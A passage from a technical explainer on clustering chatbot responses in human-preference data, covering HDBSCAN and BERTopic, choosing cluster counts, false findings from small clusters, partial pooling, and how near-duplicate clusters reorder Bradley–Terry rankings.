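The clusters are also nested, so moving from 10 to 20 only splits existing clusters and loses no comparisons. If the ranking changes between 10 and 20 clusters, the analyst can find the split that changed it, which isn't possible with k-means.

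The main drawback is the number of distances to compute. The 200,000 responses in 100,000 comparisons form about 20 billion pairs. Analysts with large datasets often use a faster method to produce many small clusters and then merge those. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network whose only users are AI agents, first sorted the comments into 3,142 topics and then used Ward's method to merge the topics into 48.

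### Density-based clustering

The study of AI agents produced its initial topics with BERTopic, a popular pipeline that all the Arena studies above except *Task-Aware Delegation Cues* also used. BERTopic embeds the texts, shortens the embeddings with UMAP, clusters them with HDBSCAN, and describes each cluster by its most distinctive words. UMAP is designed to keep neighbouring texts together when it shortens their embeddings. Chiang and colleagues shortened each prompt's embedding from 1,536 numbers to 5.

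HDBSCAN looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones. It first replaces the distance $d(a,b)$ between two texts with

$$d^*(a,b) = \max\{\text{core}(a),\ \text{core}(b),\ d(a,b)\},$$

where $\text{core}(a)$ is the distance from $a$ to its m-th nearest neighbour. A text in a sparse region has a large core distance, so this step pushes it away from everything else. The algorithm then joins all the texts into a tree with the shortest possible links and removes the links one by one, longest first. As the tree breaks up, a fragment that reaches a minimum size counts as a cluster, while the texts in smaller fragments become noise. The final clusters are those that survive over the widest range of distances.

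The analyst sets the minimum cluster size and m, usually called `min_samples`, but not k. The documentation of the hdbscan software package shows how the settings interact on images of handwritten digits. Raising the minimum size from 15 to 30 merged some clusters, and raising it to 60 left only two, with most of the images labelled as noise. Much of that loss came from `min_samples`, which defaults to the minimum size. With `min_samples` held at 15, a minimum size of 60 recovered most of the original clusters. Very small minimum sizes produce false sub-clusters, according to scikit-learn's *Demo of HDBSCAN clustering algorithm*.

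BERTopic also lets users request a number of topics, but this option can only merge the clusters that HDBSCAN finds. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) requested every number from 10 to 15 for about 271,000 Reddit texts, with a minimum cluster size of 541. In five of the six runs, HDBSCAN found the same 6 clusters. Chiang and colleagues set the minimum at 32 for their prompts and got 600 clusters. The minimum size may not explain the whole difference, since the texts also differ, but it has far more influence than the requested number.

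HDBSCAN can leave a large share of texts unclustered. De Groot, Aliannejadi and Haas found that it discarded 74% of students' comments on their courses (*Experiments on Generalizability of BERTopic on Multi-Domain Short Text*, 2022). In *The Impact of COVID-19 on Twitter Ego Networks* (2025), the chosen settings had the best cluster-quality score and the fewest outliers of those tried, but still left out about 73% of tweets. Egger reports that HDBSCAN left out an average of 19% of texts across four standard collections of news, forum posts and scientific abstracts (*TriTopic*, 2026).

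The loss is worse for preference data, because a comparison can contribute to the ranking only if both of its responses belong to clusters. If 40% of responses are noise, and the two responses in a comparison are noise independently of each other, only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of comparisons remain. If 74% are noise, only about 7% remain. The real figures are probably higher, because a strange prompt tends to make both answers outliers, but they cannot exceed 60% and 26%. The missing responses are also the most unusual ones, which people may feel strongly about.

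One remedy is to assign each outlier to the nearest cluster afterwards. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* did this with the 40% of comments and 50% of posts that HDBSCAN had labelled as outliers. This includes every text, but half the posts in the final topics are ones that were originally too isolated to cluster. A cluster's score would reflect these loosely related members as much as its core.

Another remedy is to replace HDBSCAN with k-means inside BERTopic, as de Groot and colleagues did. This left no outliers, but the typical words within each cluster were less related to each other. Word coherence across all faculties, measured on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.091 to 0.032. The comparison favors HDBSCAN, because its clusters covered only the quarter of the comments that were easiest to cluster.

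Random variation enters mainly through UMAP, which can give different results each time it runs. Egger reports that standard methods often reach an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72 between runs. This index measures how often two clusterings agree on whether a pair of texts belongs together, with 1 meaning identical clusters and 0 meaning no more agreement than chance. Egger developed a competing tool, but Compton also warns that rerunning BERTopic with the same settings may change its output. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable but doesn't make its clusters more trustworthy. UMAP's documentation quotes Vito Zanotelli, who compares setting a seed to "signing a waiver" in which the user declares that they have checked that the main conclusions don't depend on the seed.

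### Categories proposed by a language model

A language model can also propose the clusters. In *TopicGPT* (2023), a model reads a sample of texts one at a time and either places each text under an existing topic or adds a new topic with a short label and description. The model then merges near-duplicate topics, and the software removes topics that came up too rarely. In a second stage, the model assigns texts to the remaining topics. Running the procedure again inside a topic produces subtopics.

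Granularity depends on the instructions, the example topics, the rules for merging and the threshold for removal, none of which directly controls the number of categories. *Investigating Notable Metadata Practices in PyPI Libraries* (2026) cautions that models do not consistently follow instructions about how general a topic should be, and that the merging step can combine unrelated topics. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) makes merging a separate decision. A language model uses the labels, summaries and typical documents of two similar topics, along with guidance written for the field, to decide whether to merge them. For preference data, the guidance could be to keep "declines and explains why" separate from "declines without explanation".

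A threshold for removing small categories can also delete those that hold rare kinds of response. The model must then place those responses in a less suitable category or leave them out. An analyst could instead keep an explicit "other" category and report its size.

The wording of the instructions given to a language model can affect the results more than the random seed does. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) tested a related method, in which a small language model supplies the labels for training a topic model, using five wordings with five seeds each. Wording explained about ten times as much of the variation in topic diversity as the seed did, and about five times as much of the variation in how well the topics matched known categories. It affected topic coherence no more than the seed did, so checking only coherence would have missed the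 effect of wording.

Repeating the procedure helps reveal unstable categories. *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* (2025) describes a protocol that runs the classification several times and scores the agreement between runs. But high agreement under one set of instructions shows only that the model applies those instructions consistently.

### Why neat clusters may not separate preferences

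Analysts often choose k by the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. For each text, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The text's score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

A score near 1 means the text is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, 0 means it lies on the border between two clusters, and a negative score means another cluster is closer. The analyst averages the scores over all texts for each candidate k and picks the k with the highest average.

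Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tried two to six clusters and used the silhouette score to choose three. They clustered 60 simulated raters, using the average embedding of the responses each rater had preferred and one number for response length. They had programmed three groups of 20 raters to favour concise, detailed or technical answers respectively. Three was therefore the correct number of clusters, but the silhouette score was only 0.199, and the adjusted Rand index between the clusters and the true groups was 0.443.

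Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the low silhouette score to the groups differing in style rather than meaning. The representation probably lowered the score further. Length accounted for much of the difference between the groups, but it was only one of 385 numbers describing each rater, and the researchers rescaled the numbers to have equal variance. The test conditions were also unusually favourable, because the search covered only five values of k and the data contained three clearly defined groups, which real preference data may not have.

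In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, the best silhouette score for merging comment topics was 0.160, at 48 clusters. The search stopped at 50, so a wider one might well have found a better score with more clusters. Egger's results show that a higher silhouette score doesn't always mean more meaningful clusters. BERTopic had a higher average score than Egger's tool (0.063 against 0.046), but its clusters matched the texts' known categories less closely.

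The score can mislead an analyst of preferences, as an invented example shows. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of medical lists, medical paragraphs, cooking lists and cooking paragraphs, and each comparison pairs a list with a paragraph on the same subject. The average distance between two responses is 0.25 if they share both subject and format, 0.35 if they share only the subject, 0.85 if they share only the format, and 0.90 if they share neither. Lists win 70% of the medical comparisons and 50% of the cooking ones.

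The table compares three ways to cluster these responses. Log loss measures how well the cluster scores predict votes not used to fit them. For each vote, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, so lower is better. Guessing 50% every time gives 0.693.

| Clusters | Silhouette score | Usable comparisons | Log loss on new votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, cooking | 0.66 | None | 0.693 |
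| Lists, paragraphs | 0.12 | All | 0.673 |
| All four combinations | 0.29 | All | 0.652 |

The subject clusters have by far the highest silhouette score, but they can't be used to predict any of the votes. The format clusters look barely separated, yet they show that people prefer lists overall. Clustering by both subject and format gives the best predictions because it shows that people prefer lists only in medicine. The four resulting clusters can't all be ranked against each other, however, because no comparison connects medicine to cooking.

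### Choosing the number by predicting votes

An analyst can choose the number of clusters, k, that gives the lowest log loss on held-out votes. The analyst first sets aside perhaps a fifth of the comparisons, keeping those from the same conversation together so that closely related comparisons do not end up on both sides of the split. For each candidate k, the analyst then clusters the responses, fits Bradley–Terry scores to the remaining votes, and uses the scores to predict the held-out votes.

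Every k must be tested on the same comparisons. If both responses in a comparison fall in the same cluster, the comparison should stay in the test with a prediction of 50%. If such comparisons were dropped, a coarse clustering could look good by predicting only a few easy ones, such as refusals against answers. The procedure is simplest with k-means, because a new response can be assigned to the cluster with the nearest centre. Agglomerative clustering and HDBSCAN need an extra rule for assigning test responses, because scikit-learn lists them as methods not designed for new data.

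Finer clusters can capture more differences between responses, but their scores are noisier. For a model with k clusters fitted to n comparisons, estimation error adds roughly $(k-1)/2n$ to the log loss on new votes. With 80,000 comparisons, this is about 0.00006 for 10 clusters and 0.0025 for 400. Moving from 10 to 400 clusters therefore improves predictions only if capturing the finer differences reduces log loss by more than about 0.0025. In the table above, separating the four combinations improved on the format clusters by 0.021, so 400 clusters could be worthwhile if they captured differences of that size.

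None of the Arena studies above chose k like this. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues* came closest, by checking whether its 30 prompt clusters helped to predict votes. The possible outcomes were a win for either side, a tie and an invalid vote. Adding the clusters to a prediction model that already used the two chatbots' identities and the difference between their responses' embeddings raised accuracy from 54.1% to 54.8%. The design left little room for a larger gain, because both responses share the prompt's cluster and the prediction model had no terms for how each chatbot performed in each cluster. The clusters could therefore help to predict ties but could hardly help to predict which chatbot would win. The check also used only one value of k, so it can't show whether 10 or 100 clusters would have done better.

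Choosing k by how well the clusters predict votes can produce clusters that are hard to describe. Several values of k may also predict votes about equally well, in which case the analyst can reasonably take the smallest k whose log loss is within the margin of error of the best. The chosen clusters will look slightly better than they are when judged on the votes used to choose k, so a final estimate of how much people prefer one cluster to another needs separate votes.

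### What finer clusters cost in precision

Predictions from one score per cluster can survive fine division, but direct comparisons between two particular clusters cannot. Suppose there are N comparisons and k clusters of equal size, and responses are paired at random. The chance that the first response comes from cluster A and the second from cluster B is $1/k^2$, and the reverse is equally likely. Each pair of clusters therefore gets about

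$$\frac{2N}{k^2}$$

comparisons. For clusters that are about equally popular, a win rate based on n comparisons has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, and the true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. The cluster's overall win rate rests on many more votes. There are 2N responses in all, so each cluster makes about $2N/k$ appearances. (A fraction 1/k of these are against members of the same cluster and don't count, which matters little unless k is small.)

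With 100,000 comparisons, the two kinds of win rate have the following precision:

| Clusters | Comparisons per pair of clusters | Standard error | Appearances per cluster | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.011 | 20,000 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.11 | 2,000 | 0.011 |
| 400 | 1.25 | Too few to estimate | 500 | 0.022 |

With k = 10 clusters, an analyst can tell whether annotators prefer cluster A to cluster B 53% or 50% of the time. At k = 100, the analyst would struggle to tell 65% from 50%. At k = 400, about 29% of the 79,800 pairs of clusters are never compared. A cluster's overall win rate stays much more reliable as k grows, because the number of appearances per cluster falls as 1/k, while the number of comparisons per pair falls as 1/k².

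A Bradley–Terry fit can rank two clusters that were never compared directly by using their results against shared opponents. That ranking depends heavily on the assumption that one score describes how a cluster performs against every other cluster. At k = 10, the analyst can check the assumption by comparing predicted and observed win rates for all 45 pairs. At k = 400, the analysis relies more on the assumption, but there are almost no observed comparisons to check an individual prediction against.

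Real clusters differ in size, so small ones are compared with each other even less often. If responses are paired at random, two clusters with shares p and q of the responses will be compared about 2Npq times in N comparisons. In the *Chatbot Arena* data, the largest of the 600 prompt clusters held about 1% of prompts, and the shares soon dropped below 0.5%. If responses divided in the same way, the largest cluster would be compared with one holding a 0.5% share about 10 times in 100,000 comparisons. Two clusters of 0.2% each would be compared less than once on average. Real pairings aren't random, because both responses answer the same prompt. Clusters that suit the same prompts will therefore be compared more often than this estimate, and others hardly ever.

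Chiang and colleagues used their 600 clusters to show how varied people's prompts were, not to rank the clusters, and many small clusters suit that purpose. To test whether the clusters could be used to distinguish models, they drew 30 prompts from each of several clusters and had GPT-4 Turbo judge an earlier version of GPT-4 against Llama 2. GPT-4 won 96.7% on prompts about programming games in Python and 53.3% on requests for film recommendations. With 30 prompts per cluster, that difference is far too large to be chance. GPT-4 also won 66.7% on poetry, but that is only about one standard error above its result on films, so the sample doesn't show that its advantage was larger in poetry.

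### False findings from small clusters

Even if people have no preferences, an analyst who tests enough clusters will find some that appear to win or lose. Suppose there are 400 clusters with 500 appearances each, and every cluster's true win rate is 50%. A standard 5% test flags any cluster with a win rate above about 54.4% or below about 45.6%. It will flag about 20 clusters by chance, half of them as liked and half as disliked. The top cluster will typically have a win rate of nearly 57%. An analyst who reads its responses will probably find a shared feature and a plausible reason why people like it.

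The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 400 clusters, a win rate must exceed about 58.6% to count as a finding. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also misses most real preferences. A cluster with a true win rate of 55% would pass about once in 20 attempts.

The danger is greatest when analysts pick a winner in each of many small groups. Bhandarkar and colleagues ranked models by win rate within each of their 29 topics. Llama2-70b-steerlm-chat was among the leaders for questions about HTML forms, and mistral-7b-instruct for aerodynamics, although neither was among the five models with the most wins overall. The researchers suggest that such rankings can help people choose a model for specialized tasks. But the ten largest topics held over 78% of the classified conversations, so the other 19 averaged about 1% each, divided among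 dozens of models. If 50 equally good models each appeared 12 times in a topic, the chance that at least one won 10 or more would be 62%. Without the number of votes behind each result, the topic rankings are weak evidence that a model has a speciality.

Small samples can also create a majority cycle, where most annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose people like three clusters equally. Each of the three pairings is then a coin toss, so there are eight equally likely combinations. Two of these are cycles (one in each direction), so a false cycle appears one time in four, ignoring exact ties. With 100 equally liked clusters, there are 161,700 groups of three, and about 40,000 would form cycles. An analyst could mistake this for evidence that human preferences are deeply inconsistent.

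If the clusters are equally liked, more votes make the winning margins in such a cycle smaller but don't make the cycle less likely. When there is a real order, more votes do make a cycle less likely. Suppose annotators prefer A to B and B to C 55% of the time, and A to C 60% of the time. A cycle appears about one time in six with 21 comparisons per pair, but almost never with 2,001. Real majority cycles can exist, so the analyst has to check whether all three margins are larger than chance would produce.

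### Partial pooling

The usual choice is between trusting each small cluster's own win rate, which is noisy, and merging the small clusters, which hides their differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each cluster's estimate towards the average of all clusters, with larger moves for clusters that have fewer votes. If a cluster has an observed win rate $w$ from n appearances, and the average is 50%, the pooled estimate is

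$$0.5 + B(w-0.5), \qquad B = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 0.25/n}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the clusters' true win rates, and $0.25/n$ is the sampling variance of an observed rate near 50%. B is close to 1 for a cluster with many votes and close to 0 for one with very few.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05, so most true win rates lie between 40% and 60%. One cluster has won 21 of its 30 appearances (70%), and another has won 1,160 of 2,000 (58%). B is 0.23 for the small cluster and 0.95 for the large one, which gives pooled estimates of 54.6% and 57.6%. The large cluster now ranks first, because a true rate near 70% would be very unusual and 30 votes are too few to establish it.

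We can estimate $\tau$ from the data. If every cluster has 500 appearances, chance gives their observed win rates a variance of 0.25/500 = 0.0005, or a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 3 points, the variance is 0.0009. Subtracting 0.0005 leaves 0.0004 for real differences, so $\tau$ is 0.02 and B is 0.44. A cluster that won 57% then has an estimate of about 53%. If the observed standard deviation is only 2.2 points, chance accounts for all of the variance, and all 400 estimates become 50%, including those for the 20 clusters that passed the 5% test by chance.

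The same method helps with pairs of clusters that are rarely compared. The analyst can pool each observed win rate towards the rate that the Bradley–Terry scores predict. Suppose the scores predict that A beats B 52% of the time, and A won the only comparison between them. If true rates typically differ from the predictions by about 5 percentage points, the pooled estimate is 52.5% instead of 100%. Bradley–Terry predictions always put the clusters in a single order, so a cycle can appear in the pooled rates only where enough votes outweigh the predictions. The penalty on large Bradley–Terry scores similarly pulls clusters with few comparisons towards the average more strongly than clusters with many.

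Partial pooling gives better estimates overall, but it can be badly wrong about a rare cluster that people strongly like or dislike. With only 30 appearances, a cluster with a true win rate of 70% can have the same observed rate as a lucky cluster with a true rate of 50%, and the formula pulls both towards the average by the same amount. Pooling towards the average of a larger cluster of similar responses reduces this problem, and agglomerative clustering provides these larger clusters because its clusters are nested. Suppose a small cluster of apologetic refusals wins 12 of 30 comparisons (40%), while refusals as a whole win 25%. With $\tau$ at 0.05, pooling towards the average of all responses gives about 48%, which makes apologetic refusals look almost as popular as ordinary answers. Pooling towards the average for refusals gives about 29%, which is more believable for a kind of refusal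 that people slightly prefer to others.

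## Aggregating when near-duplicates fall in separate clusters

Near-duplicates are responses so alike that annotators value them almost equally. If an analyst puts them in two clusters instead of one, the order of the *other* clusters can change. Collecting more votes fixes the noise that fine clusters add to win rates, but it doesn't prevent this reordering, which can happen even if the analyst knows every win rate exactly.

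### The Paris experiment

Procaccia and colleagues demonstrated the problem with descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote the descriptions, each focused on food, art or romance. The same model simulated the annotators, each instructed to act as one of three types of visitor. Each type really liked one topic, was mildly interested in another and very uninterested in the third.

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested | Very uninterested |
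|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

For each comparison, the researchers drew two topics at random (sometimes the same one twice), had the model write a new description for each, and asked a randomly drawn visitor to choose. They collected 1,000 comparisons, then another 1,000 with "restaurants" added as a fourth topic. The visitors' instructions still mentioned only food, art and romance, so a description of the city's restaurants was in effect another description of its food.

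The researchers trained a small neural network on each dataset to score descriptions from their embeddings, and averaged the scores over 20 training runs. Romance had the highest average score with the first dataset, and art had the highest with the second. The visitors' tastes were the same in both datasets, but food descriptions made up about a third of the first and about half of the second.

Chance alone might explain the change, although Procaccia and colleagues argue that the datasets are too large for that. If every visitor always chose the topic they liked more, a new sample of 1,000 comparisons on the original three topics would still put art above romance roughly one time in ten. Averaging over 20 training runs doesn't remove this sampling variation, because every run uses the same comparisons. The researchers also say that the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is,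 since a plain request to describe Paris might not produce such distinct types of answer. A calculation that involves no sampling provides better evidence.

### Why more food descriptions helped art

Suppose each visitor always chooses the topic they like more. Romance then beats art 70% of the time, art beats food 70% of the time, and food beats romance 60% of the time. If the three topics are equally common, and a match between two descriptions on the same topic counts as half a win, the average win rates are

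$$\text{romance: } \frac{0.5+0.7+0.4}{3}=0.533, \qquad \text{art: } \frac{0.3+0.5+0.7}{3}=0.500, \qquad \text{food: } \frac{0.6+0.3+0.5}{3}=0.467.$$

Now add restaurants as a fourth topic that visitors treat exactly like food:

$$\text{romance: } \frac{0.5+0.7+0.4+0.4}{4}=0.500, \qquad \text{art: } \frac{0.3+0.5+0.7+0.7}{4}=0.550.$$

Food and restaurants each get 0.475. Art moves into first place because it beats food, which is now counted twice, and romance drops because it loses to food. Food gains little from being duplicated.

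Bradley–Terry scores rank items in the same order as these win rates, so their order changes too. With food set at 0, the three-topic fit gives art 0.13 and romance 0.27, while the four-topic fit gives art 0.30 and romance 0.10. Training can magnify these small gaps. Halpern and colleagues give a formula for idealized training in which a response's probability is multiplied by $\exp(\beta r)$, where $r$ is its score and $\beta$ measures how hard the developer optimizes. If $\beta$ is 10, art's 0.2 lead in the four-topic fit means that training multiplies the odds of choosing art over romance by about seven.

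The effect occurs even when visitors aren't perfectly consistent. In the proof by Procaccia and colleagues, each type of visitor chooses its favourite over its second choice about 91% of the time and over its third choice about 99% of the time. Duplicating one of the three items still changes which of the other two ranks first.

Duplicates distort the ranking only if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong about people's choices. The three-topic fit, for example, predicts that romance beats food about 57% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. If one score per topic could predict every pairing exactly, those scores would be the best fit for any mix of topics, and duplicates would do no harm. The earlier check of predicted against observed win rates for each pair of clusters can therefore help detect the problem. Large gaps mean that the ranking may depend on how common each kind of response is.

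### Independence of clones

Voting theorists call the missing property independence of clones, which Tideman proposed in 1987 as a requirement for voting rules. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) defines two candidates as clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. If a rule is independent of clones, removing one of the pair never changes whether any candidate outside the pair wins. If either clone would have won, the one that remains wins.

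*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) gives the example of a group choosing a restaurant, in which 52% prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If its supporters divide evenly between the floors, each floor gets 26% of first choices, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

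In that election, the clones hurt each other by splitting their votes. With average win rates, clones mainly affect other responses, helping those that beat them and hurting those that lose to them. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) explains that independence of clones stops candidates from influencing an election by nominating others similar to themselves or to their opponents. In the Paris example, someone could make art win by generating more descriptions of food.

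Clones don't have to be equally popular. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, trained a small language model on simulated preferences about colours. In one test, 40% of the population ranked red first, then green, then blue, while 60% ranked blue first, then red, then green. Red and green are next to each other in both rankings, so they are clones, although everyone prefers red to green. When the only options were red and blue, the model trained with standard RLHF nearly always answered blue, the majority's choice. When the researchers added green, it nearly always answered red. Red wins every comparison with green, which raises its average win rate to 0.633, above blue's 0.567. An analyst who puts a weaker version of a response in its own cluster can raise the stronger version's average win rate in the same way.

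Delemazure's definition is hard to apply to clusters of single-use responses, because no annotator ranks the clusters. Conitzer and colleagues describe a looser definition, under which two options are clones if they win and lose majority comparisons against the same opponents. An analyst can also check whether two clusters have similar win rates against every other cluster and each win about half of the comparisons between them.

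Two clusters can pass this check even when people see them as different. Suppose half of annotators prefer jokes to plain answers and plain answers to citations, and the other half have the opposite ranking. All three pairings then split 50–50, so jokes and citations look like duplicates in the totals, although no annotator values them equally. The analyst also needs to read the responses.

### Why merging duplicates may not help

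An analyst who notices that restaurants and food are the same topic might merge the two clusters and fit the model again. With comparison weighting, where every comparison counts equally, this leaves the Bradley–Terry scores exactly as they were. To see why, let $n_{ab}$ be the number of times item $a$ beat item $b$. The fit without a penalty minimizes

$$L(r) = \sum_{a,b} n_{ab}\,\log\bigl(1+\exp(-(r_a-r_b))\bigr).$$

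Exact duplicates that are compared with the same mix of opponents have the same win rates, so they get the same score. With equal scores, the terms for food against romance and restaurants against romance contain the same logarithm, so their counts can be added, which is also what merging the clusters does. Each comparison between food and restaurants contributes log 2 whatever that shared score is, so these comparisons don't affect the fit. The losses before and after merging therefore differ only by a constant, and the same scores minimize both.

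The win rates confirm this. After the merge, food makes up half of the opponents, so romance still has a win rate of 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.500, and art still has 0.550. In real data the scores may change slightly, because the duplicates' results differ by chance and because any penalty on large scores now applies to one item instead of two.

Cluster weighting gives romance, art and food a third of the weight each, however many responses they contain. This restores the original result, with romance first at 0.533.

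Procaccia and colleagues say that combining the data for exact duplicates is enough to fix the standard method. This is true of the version they analyse, which uses the share of comparisons won in each pairing and weights every pairing equally, but not of the usual RLHF loss, which adds up individual comparisons.

Cluster weighting has its own weakness. Suppose an analyst randomly splits the food descriptions, which make up a third of the original dataset, into two clusters. The table shows which topic comes first under each rule.

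| Food's share of descriptions | Food clusters | Comparison weighting | Cluster weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | One | Romance | Romance |
| One third | Two | Romance | Art |
| One half | One | Art | Romance |
| One half | Two | Art | Art |

The winner depends on how many food descriptions the model wrote under comparison weighting, and on how many food clusters the analyst made under cluster weighting. Switching from one rule to the other therefore replaces one source of error with another, unless the analyst has good reason to trust the mix of responses or the choice of clusters.

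### Choosing between the two rules

Comparison weighting is right when the mix of responses is part of the question. Suppose half of a chatbot's descriptions of Paris are about food, and its developer wants to know how often users would prefer an art description to the one they would otherwise get. Cluster weighting would give the wrong figure. The correct answer is 55%, but it applies only to that mix of descriptions.

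Cluster weighting is right when the clusters are real options, such as three house styles that a company is choosing between. It is less suitable for clusters that an algorithm found. A cluster of garbled replies might hold 0.1% of responses but would count as much as any other opponent, so other clusters would get credit for beating replies that users almost never see.

Cluster weighting can also be much noisier than comparison weighting. The analyst calculates a win rate for each pair of clusters and gives these rates equal weight when averaging them. If two of ten clusters met only four times, the win rate between them has a standard error of about 0.25. That rate makes up a tenth of both clusters' averages, so it adds an error of about 0.025 to each. This is six times the standard error of 0.004 that a cluster with 20,000 appearances would have under comparison weighting. If two clusters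 never met, the analyst has to estimate the missing rate from a model.

Often neither rule is clearly right, and the analyst can instead report how the ranking depends on the mix. Let $f$ be food's share of the descriptions, with the rest divided equally between romance and art. The average win rates are then

$$\text{romance: } 0.6-0.2f, \qquad \text{art: } 0.4+0.3f.$$

Romance leads if food's share is below 40%, and art leads if it is above 40%. Readers can use this threshold to judge whether the result applies to their own case.

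Another solution is to nest the clusters, giving each broad cluster equal weight and dividing that weight among the smaller clusters inside it. Food and restaurants would share a broad cluster and get a sixth each, while romance and art would get a third each. Splitting food further would not change the weights of romance or art, although the choice of broad clusters still would.

### Weighting responses by their distance from others

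The modified fit that Procaccia and colleagues designed, which gives less weight to responses with close neighbours, needs no clusters. Let $S$ be the space of all possible responses, represented by their embeddings. The weight $w(a)$ of a response is the share of $S$ that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset, with ties divided evenly. The fit then minimizes

$$\sum_{a,b} w(a)\,w(b)\,p(a \text{ beats } b)\,\log\bigl(1+\exp(-(r_a-r_b))\bigr) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a w(a)\,r_a^2.$$

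Here $p$ is the observed share of comparisons with $b$ that $a$ wins. The scores rank responses by a weighted average win rate, in which opponents in crowded regions count for less. If responses are spread evenly over the space, the weights are equal and the ranking is the same as in the standard fit.

The researchers prove that if a new response is close enough to an existing one, the two get nearly the same score and the existing scores barely change. The guaranteed limit on the change shrinks with the square root of the distance, so halving the limit requires a duplicate four times as close. The proof assumes that annotators' opinions change only gradually as embeddings change. Ordinary embeddings can violate this badly, as in the earlier example where changing two words reversed the opinion in a comment but left its embedding almost the same. The method could then treat opposite opinions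 as near-duplicates.

In the Paris experiment, the weighted method gave each topic about the same average score with and without the restaurant descriptions. The researchers estimated the weights by drawing 100,000 random points from a cube in the embedding space and finding the nearest description to each, an average of about 50 points per description. They acknowledge that much of the cube may not correspond to sensible answers, so they also tried a second space, restricted to points whose coordinates were within a factor of two of those of an actual description. Romance came first in both datasets. This gives some reassurance about the choice of space, but both tests used the same embedding model and distance measure, and the guarantee depends on those too.

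Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object that the weights can behave strangely, as an example from Procaccia and colleagues shows. Three responses sit at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square, and the one at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate at (0.9, 1) cuts the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the duplicate 0.395, because the duplicate is closer to nearly all of the space that the original used to cover. As the duplicate moves closer still, the original's weight falls towards zero, then jumps to 0.1875 when the two become identical, because the tie rule gives them equal weight.

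This does little harm in theory, because the theory assumes many comparisons for every pair of responses, so it hardly matters which of two near-duplicates the win rates come from. It could matter a great deal when each response is compared only once and so has a single vote. In this example, one annotator's vote would count about 16 times as much as another's on an almost identical response.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer also show that some reasonable requirements conflict. For example, one response may be far from a tight group of three that gets half of the weight. If the three are equally far apart, symmetry gives each a sixth. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, treating those two as duplicates gives them an eighth each and the third a quarter. This remains true however small the group becomes, so three practically identical responses can have very unequal weights.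 They prefer to keep the weights of close neighbours similar, and accept that a new duplicate may change the weights of nearby responses as long as it hardly affects those farther away. They developed their method for combining tests in AI benchmarks, and it too requires the user to supply a measure of distance.

### Real majority cycles

The Paris visitors' preferences form a majority cycle. Most prefer romance to art, most prefer art to food, and most prefer food to romance. Every visitor has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when their choices are added up.

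A real cycle becomes clearer with more votes, unlike the false cycles that small samples can produce. In the three-topic dataset, a third of the comparisons are between descriptions on the same topic, which leaves about 222 for each pair of topics. With that many comparisons, a 60% win rate for food over romance would be three standard errors above 50%, and the two 70% win rates would be much further above it. An analyst could therefore be fairly confident that this cycle was real.

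When majority preferences form a cycle, any ranking of the items, including one from a Bradley–Terry fit, must contradict at least one majority, and different rules contradict different ones. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, where A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Ranking by average win rate puts C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, puts A first. Ranked Pairs puts B first, because it accepts majority results from the largest margin to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle.

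### How other rules handle the duplicate

Some of these rules would have kept romance first in the Paris example. Ranked Pairs accepts romance's win over art and art's win over food, since both have margins of 40 percentage points. It then skips food's win over romance, which has a margin of only 20 points. Romance comes first, even after food is split into exact duplicates. Ranked Pairs needs only the results between pairs of clusters, so an analyst can use it with single-use responses. Instant runoff needs complete rankings, which single comparisons don't provide.

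Counting majority wins doesn't avoid the problem. With three topics, each wins once and loses once, so they tie. When food is split into food and restaurants, art has two wins, food and restaurants each have one win and one tie, and romance has one win, so art comes first. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers effectively use this rule when they reduce several annotators' votes on a pair of responses to a majority label before fitting the model. If each response is used only once and each pair gets one vote, there are no votes to combine, but an analyst could still take the majority vote for each pair of clusters.

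Another approach is to choose a mix of items instead of a single winner. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities $p$ such that no other mix beats it on average. If $M(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$ minus the share who prefer $b$ to $a$, the condition is

$$\sum_a p(a)\,M(a,b) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } b.$$

If one item beats every other by majority, it gets a probability of 1. In a three-way cycle, each item's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Romance gets 0.4 from art's margin over food, art gets 0.2 from food's margin over romance, and food gets 0.4 from romance's margin over art. These already add up to 1, so they need no rescaling. Against this mix, every topic breaks even. Art, for example, loses to romance by 0.4 × 0.4 (the margin weighted by romance's probability) and beats food by the same amount.

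| Rule | Food in one cluster | Food split into exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|
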